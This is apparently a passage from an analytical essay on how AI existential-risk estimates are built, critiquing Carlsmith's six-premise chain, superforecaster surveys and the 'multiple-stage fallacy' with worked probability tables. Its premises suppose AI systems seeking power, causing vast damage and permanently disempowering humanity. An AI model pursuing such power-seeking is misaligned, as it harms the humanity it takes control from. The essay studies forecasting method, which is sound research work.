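| Good Judgment superforecasters | 2023 | Extinction, or drastically reduced potential, through loss of control of AGI, if AGI exists by 2070 | 2200 | 6% |
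| Adversarial collaboration, concerned group | published 2024 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration, sceptical group | published 2024 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |

The tournament figures come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the event. They cover every cause of extinction, so the medians for AI alone can't be higher. But they leave out futures in which people survive under the permanent control of AI systems, and most of the chains include those futures. One participant later wrote that their subgroup hardly argued, and that most superforecasters did not engage with the arguments in depth.

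Good Judgment's 6% came from the same project as the superforecasters' answers to the six premises. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 40% chance, so the 6% implies a risk of about 2.4% from worlds in which AGI arrives by then. Their overall answer for the six premises was 1%. The two figures may be consistent, because the 2.4% covers another 130 years in which things could go wrong. The 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with their 80% for APS systems by the same date. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith doubted that they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

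The institute's later study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together experts who were worried about AI and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. The 167-fold gap between their answers partly reflects how the participants were chosen, so neither figure represents experts or forecasters in general. The two sides looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Neither side moved much toward the other during the study. They expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20.

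## Whether multiplying stages makes AI risk estimates too low

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a mistake he had seen repeatedly, in which someone lists many stages, multiplies their probabilities, and gets a figure that is far too low. Critics have suspected that this mistake affects both Carlsmith's chain and the 2.6% estimate by Bentham's Bulldog. If they are right, some estimates of AI risk are low more because of the method than because the danger is small.

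### The Trump forecast

Yudkowsky's best-known example comes from the 2016 American election. In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces part of his explanation. He had divided the race into six stages and assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each one:

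```
0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.016
```

Trump won the nomination. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis, which has three parts:

1. People fail to condition on the earlier stages. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 collecting delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already been winning until March. Even people who know the rule revise too little, he argued, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen.
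2. People avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% can't give more than 53% to an event with six stages, or 12% to one with twenty. A motivated sceptic will therefore be tempted to list more stages.
3. People treat every stage as necessary when the event could happen without some of them. Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

Silver came to agree that his figure was too low. A MetaFilter thread, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach those figures, he would have needed to give each stage a probability between 68% and 73% instead of 50%.

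But Silver explained the error differently. HotAir's *Nate Silver ponders how he got Trump so wrong* (2016) quotes him as saying that the early odds were educated guesses with no statistical model behind them, and that he had been slow to change his mind. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and added that the data had pointed toward Trump for a long time. Morris (2016) wrote in *Fortune* that Silver's team had compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two earlier candidates whose support hadn't lasted. Someone who used that comparison without breaking the forecast into stages might also have said 2%. We don't know what Silver would have said without the stages, so we can't tell whether they made his forecast worse.

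Trump's nomination was about eight times as likely under a forecast of 12.5% as under one of 1.6%. That counts against Silver's number, but it is only weak evidence about multiplication in general, especially since people remember this forecast because the outcome was surprising. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2% to each of 50 unrelated events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

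To show that chains usually produce estimates that are too low, someone would have to collect many of them without regard to whether the predicted events happened. For example, if forecasters used chains to give 40 events a 5% chance each, about two should happen. If six did, that would suggest the estimates were about three times too low. Kaufman made a similar point in 2016, when he asked for more examples of the method succeeding or failing.

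### Defences of multiplying

The chain rule is exact however many stages there are, so any error must come from the probabilities or from the choice of stages.

Kaufman was defending one of his own posts, which Yudkowsky had called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post was about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. One of his chains, in *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, put the odds of success at 1 in 567. He replied that each probability already assumed that nothing earlier had gone wrong. He wasn't a motivated sceptic either, since he wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if his estimate had passed a threshold he set beforehand.

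He conceded some of the criticism. He wrote that it is very hard to imagine having actually seen the earlier stages happen. His first attempt also had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which alone divided the final answer by four.

Kaufman's defence of leaving out alternative routes was weaker than it looks. His chain assumed that someone would scan and emulate the frozen brain, and he gave physical revival a chance of less than 0.1%. But the chain's total was only 1 in 567, or about 0.18%, so a second route with a 0.1% chance would raise it by more than half. Leaving out an unlikely route causes a larger proportional error when the total is smaller.

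Kaufman's positive evidence came from marketing, where people routinely multiply the stages of a "conversion funnel". If 10,000 people see an advertisement, 3% click on it, 20% of those choose a product and half of those pay, the company makes 30 sales. He said such estimates do much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gave no figures. The comparison has limited relevance to AI, because a company can count its customers at every stage and correct any percentage that is wrong.

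Carlsmith accepted in his report that his own numbers might suffer from the fallacy. But he pointed out that people who forecast the conclusion directly, or reduce the argument to one or two premises, can overlook how much has to happen. Some events do require many things, and finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. Experiments on conjunctions support his concern about direct forecasts, since people who judge a combined probability by intuition tend to overestimate it.

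To check for framing effects, he also restated the argument as a list of ways to *avoid* catastrophe. The last column below shows how much each one contributes.

| By 2070 | Probability, if none of the earlier ones holds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems aren't feasible | 35% | 35.0 points |
| There are no strong incentives to build them | 20% | 13.0 |
| Aligned ones aren't much harder to build | 60% | 31.2 |
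| They don't cause $1 trillion of damage by seeking power | 35% | 7.3 |
| Humanity doesn't permanently lose power | 60% | 8.1 |
| Losing power isn't an existential catastrophe | 5% | 0.3 |
| **Total** | | **94.9** |

The total has to be 100% minus the original product, because Carlsmith subtracted each premise from 100%. The list shows where the safety comes from. Almost a third of it depends on aligned systems not being much harder to build, which readers can judge for themselves. Carlsmith found cross-checks like this somewhat helpful but doubted that they did much to reduce bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

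### Conditioning in the AI chains

Bentham's Bulldog also anticipated the charge, saying he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier stages. Harms answered that an estimator can say this and still make the mistake.

The two alignment stages show why it is hard to tell whether an estimate is too low. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align AI, and another 30% that better methods fail too. If ordinary training failed, that would be some evidence that alignment is hard, which should raise the second probability. Perhaps he would have said 15% without that evidence and had already doubled it. If he made no adjustment and the right figure was 60%, his overall estimate should have been 5.2% instead of 2.6%. We would need to know both what he would have said without that evidence and what the right figure is.

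Conditioning on earlier stages can also lower a later probability. Carlsmith expected serious incidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. A trillion dollars of damage might therefore make people better at containing AI. But damage on that scale would also mean they had responded inadequately to earlier warnings, which is a bad sign for their ability to contain AI afterward. Anyone estimating the fifth premise has to weigh these effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger.

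The less likely someone thinks the damage is, the more they have to reconsider when they suppose it has happened. The superforecasters gave the fourth premise 25% and the fifth only 5%. If the fourth premise is true, human defences have already done worse than the superforecasters expected.

Multiplying stages can also make risk estimates too high. Harms imagined someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and who gives each year a 99% chance of survival because that feels reasonable. The chance of surviving all 100 years is then 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of catastrophe. Because the stages multiply to give the chance of survival, reluctance to go above 99% for any year makes the risk look larger.

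### What the reviewers' answers show

One analyst informally checked the answers from Carlsmith's reviewers for signs that people's errors on different premises are correlated. The analyst left out one anonymous reviewer, converted each answer to the logarithm of its odds, and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive.

If each of the 15 correlations had an independent 50% chance of being positive, a result at least that lopsided would happen only 0.4% of the time. But they aren't independent, because one reviewer who gives high answers throughout raises them all. Soares did so, and because he had merged the premises into three, the analyst had to split two of his answers into five high ones. The analyst put almost no weight on the significance test.

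Sorting Thorstad, Garfinkel, Tarsney, Nanda, Lifland and Kokotajlo by the probability they gave the third premise (alignment is much harder) also sorts them by the probability they gave the fifth (humanity loses power), apart from a tie. The reviewers probably disagree about something more general, such as how suddenly AI will improve or how well institutions cope with new dangers, and that disagreement affects several of their answers.

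Such agreement between a person's answers makes the final estimates vary much more. The figures here cover five people and exclude Thorstad, whose answers are so low that they would dominate the calculation. If the five people's disagreements about different premises were unrelated, their products would typically differ from the group's geometric mean by a factor of 2.5. The actual factor is 5.4, about what six equally variable premises would produce if each pair had a correlation of 0.5. Five people are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, and this estimate is probably too high because the five span most of the range of answers.

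None of this shows that a typical reviewer's product is too low. Suppose one reviewer expects sudden progress and gives the third and fifth premises 75% and 95%, while another expects gradual progress and gives them 15% and 30%. Answers to the two premises are then correlated across reviewers, even if both reviewers conditioned perfectly. At least one reviewer is wrong about the speed of progress, and that person's errors probably all lie in the same direction, which could be up or down. To find out whether someone fails to condition, a researcher would have to ask the same person about a premise with and without assuming the earlier ones, and know how much the answer should change.

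The correlations matter more when someone combines several people's estimates. Averaging the six reviewers' answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.8%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the products gives 14.4%. The first method mixes one reviewer's view of alignment with another's view of human defences, so it loses the connection between each reviewer's own answers.

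### Reluctance to give extreme probabilities

If people estimate probabilities too close to 0.5, their estimates will be too low for likely steps and too high for unlikely ones. The AI risk chains contain both kinds of steps, so the overall effect depends on the estimator.

We can get a rough idea of its size from the first Basel experiment, where squaring the odds implied by the students' average answers comes close to the true probabilities. An answer of 0.825 is odds of 4.7 to 1, which squared gives 22 to 1, or a probability of 0.96, compared with a true 0.95. An answer of 0.325 becomes 0.19, compared with a true 0.20. The method is less accurate for very unlikely events, where an answer of 0.255 becomes 0.10, compared with a true 0.05.

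The next table shows what would happen to the AI chains if all their probabilities needed the same adjustment.

| | Product as stated | Product after squaring the odds of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 18% |
| Lifland | 30% | 64% |
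| Kokotajlo | 44% | 80% |

These aren't corrected estimates, because the students were judging marbles they had seen, and nobody knows whether people who think about AI for a living avoid extreme answers to the same degree. But the table shows that avoiding extreme answers can make the final estimate either too low or too high. Carlsmith's estimate hardly changes, because the effect on his two premises below 50% almost cancels the effect on the four above it. The high estimates roughly double, while the superforecasters' falls by a factor of 40. If everyone is reluctant to give extreme probabilities, people disagree about AI risk more than their estimates suggest.

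Carlsmith's estimate is much more sensitive to errors that all favour the same conclusion. Suppose that each of his premises is wrong by ten percentage points, with 100% as the maximum:

```
All 10 points lower    0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.016
As stated              0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051
All 10 points higher   0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.127
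```

The result ranges from 1.6% to 12.7%, a factor of almost eight, and few people could confidently claim to know any of these probabilities to within ten points. If each error were equally likely to be up or down, independently of the others, the product would usually be between about 3% and 7%.

### Routes outside the chain

How much the omitted routes lower an estimate depends on which premises a catastrophe could do without.

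An existential catastrophe from AI could hardly happen unless Carlsmith's last three premises were true. If AI systems permanently take power from humanity and this is an existential catastrophe, they have almost certainly done a trillion dollars of damage on the way. The earlier premises are less essential. Carlsmith noted that people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, accidentally release a system that never looked attractive to deploy, or lose control of systems that don't meet his definition of APS.

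Carlsmith's own figures show how large the omission could be. He gives a 13% chance that APS systems are feasible but the incentives are weak, and a 31.2% chance that the incentives are strong but alignment isn't much harder, for a combined 44.2%. If 3% of those cases still ended in catastrophe, they would add 1.3 percentage points to his estimate, in line with the one or two points he said he would add. If 10% did, they would add 4.4 points and bring the total to 9.6%, almost double the original. So his small adjustment is reasonable only if catastrophe is very unlikely when one of these two premises fails.

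Carlsmith also excluded dangers that don't involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using AI to seize power for themselves. That was reasonable because he was estimating one kind of risk, but a reader would be wrong to take his 5% as the total chance of existential catastrophe from AI.

### How far the experiments apply

MacGregor and Armstrong's first condition was that the target should be hard to estimate directly. AI risk clearly meets this condition, because direct estimates differ enormously and forecasters have no close precedent, whereas two of Jørgensen's software teams could remember similar projects.

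But it isn't extreme in the sense the experiments tested, where the answer was a total of at least seven digits. Carlsmith's 5% isn't close to 0. Thorstad's estimate, about 1 in 5 million, is extreme, but it is extremely small, whereas the experiments used large totals. Breaking down the estimates in those experiments may have helped by raising answers that were too low, but an AI chain tends to lower answers. That improves accuracy only if people's direct estimates of AI risk are too high, and no one knows whether they are.

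The second condition, that people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole, is difficult to assess. The five reviewers differ by a factor of at most five on any one premise and by a factor of about 100 on the product. This is only weak evidence for the condition, because a product will nearly always vary more than its parts when people's answers are positively correlated. The products should instead be compared with direct estimates that the same people made before they saw the premises, but the reviewers didn't provide any.

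There is also little reason to think that every premise is easier to estimate than the conclusion. A specialist may know a lot about whether companies want AI agents, but nobody has experience of a world in which such agents have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The experiment by Henrion and colleagues showed that it isn't enough for the premises to *feel* easier.

The chains do worst on the third condition, that errors in the parts shouldn't be strongly positively correlated. The reviewers' answers suggest that these errors are. Correlated errors can make a product less accurate than a direct estimate, as in the earlier five-factor example. But we can't conclude that this has happened to the AI chains, because we don't know how large the errors in people's direct estimates are.

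So the experiments on large quantities give little reason to expect an AI chain to be more accurate than a direct estimate. They also don't show that it will be less accurate or too low.

### Checks an estimator can make

An estimator can still look for inconsistencies, for example by regrouping the steps. Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to 25%, so he should also say about 25% if asked how likely catastrophe is once the first three premises are true. If he said 50% instead, the whole chain would come to 10%, and he would have to decide which of the last three premises he had underestimated. The check works best when the estimator answers the grouped question before multiplying, since otherwise it is easy to make the figures agree.

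Estimating the complement works similarly. The estimator judges the chance that each premise is false as a separate question, preferably on another day, instead of subtracting the premise's probability from 100% as Carlsmith did. The two answers should sum to 100%. In the first Basel experiment, the average estimates for events with true probabilities of 95% and 5% summed to about 108%, so people's answers can depend on which side of the question they consider.

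The most obvious check is to compare the product with a direct estimate of the same risk. If the direct estimate is much higher, the chain may leave out some routes to the outcome, or its probabilities may not be conditioned on the earlier steps. But the estimator may also have intuitively overestimated the chance that all the steps occur. It helps to add any missing routes first. If a gap remains, the estimator can look for a belief that affects several steps, such as how suddenly AI will improve, calculate the chain separately for each possibility, and average the results.

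These checks, and some others that follow from the earlier evidence, have different degrees of support.

| Check | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Multiply the probabilities instead of judging the combination by intuition | Good experimental support when the steps are unlikely or people judge them accurately |
| Gather more evidence on each step and keep written estimates | Some experimental support, from judgments of marbles |
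| Calculate the chain under several conditions and average | Experiments support averaging over conditions for general-knowledge questions, but nobody has tested it on chains |
| Regroup the steps | Experiments show that splitting can change judgments, but not that regrouping makes them more accurate |
| Estimate the complement separately | The Basel results show that the answers can be inconsistent, but not which one to trust |
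| Compare the product with a direct estimate | No experiment shows which to prefer for a chain, and averaging them helps only in some cases |
| Add routes outside the chain | No experiments, but reactor accidents show that omitted routes can matter |
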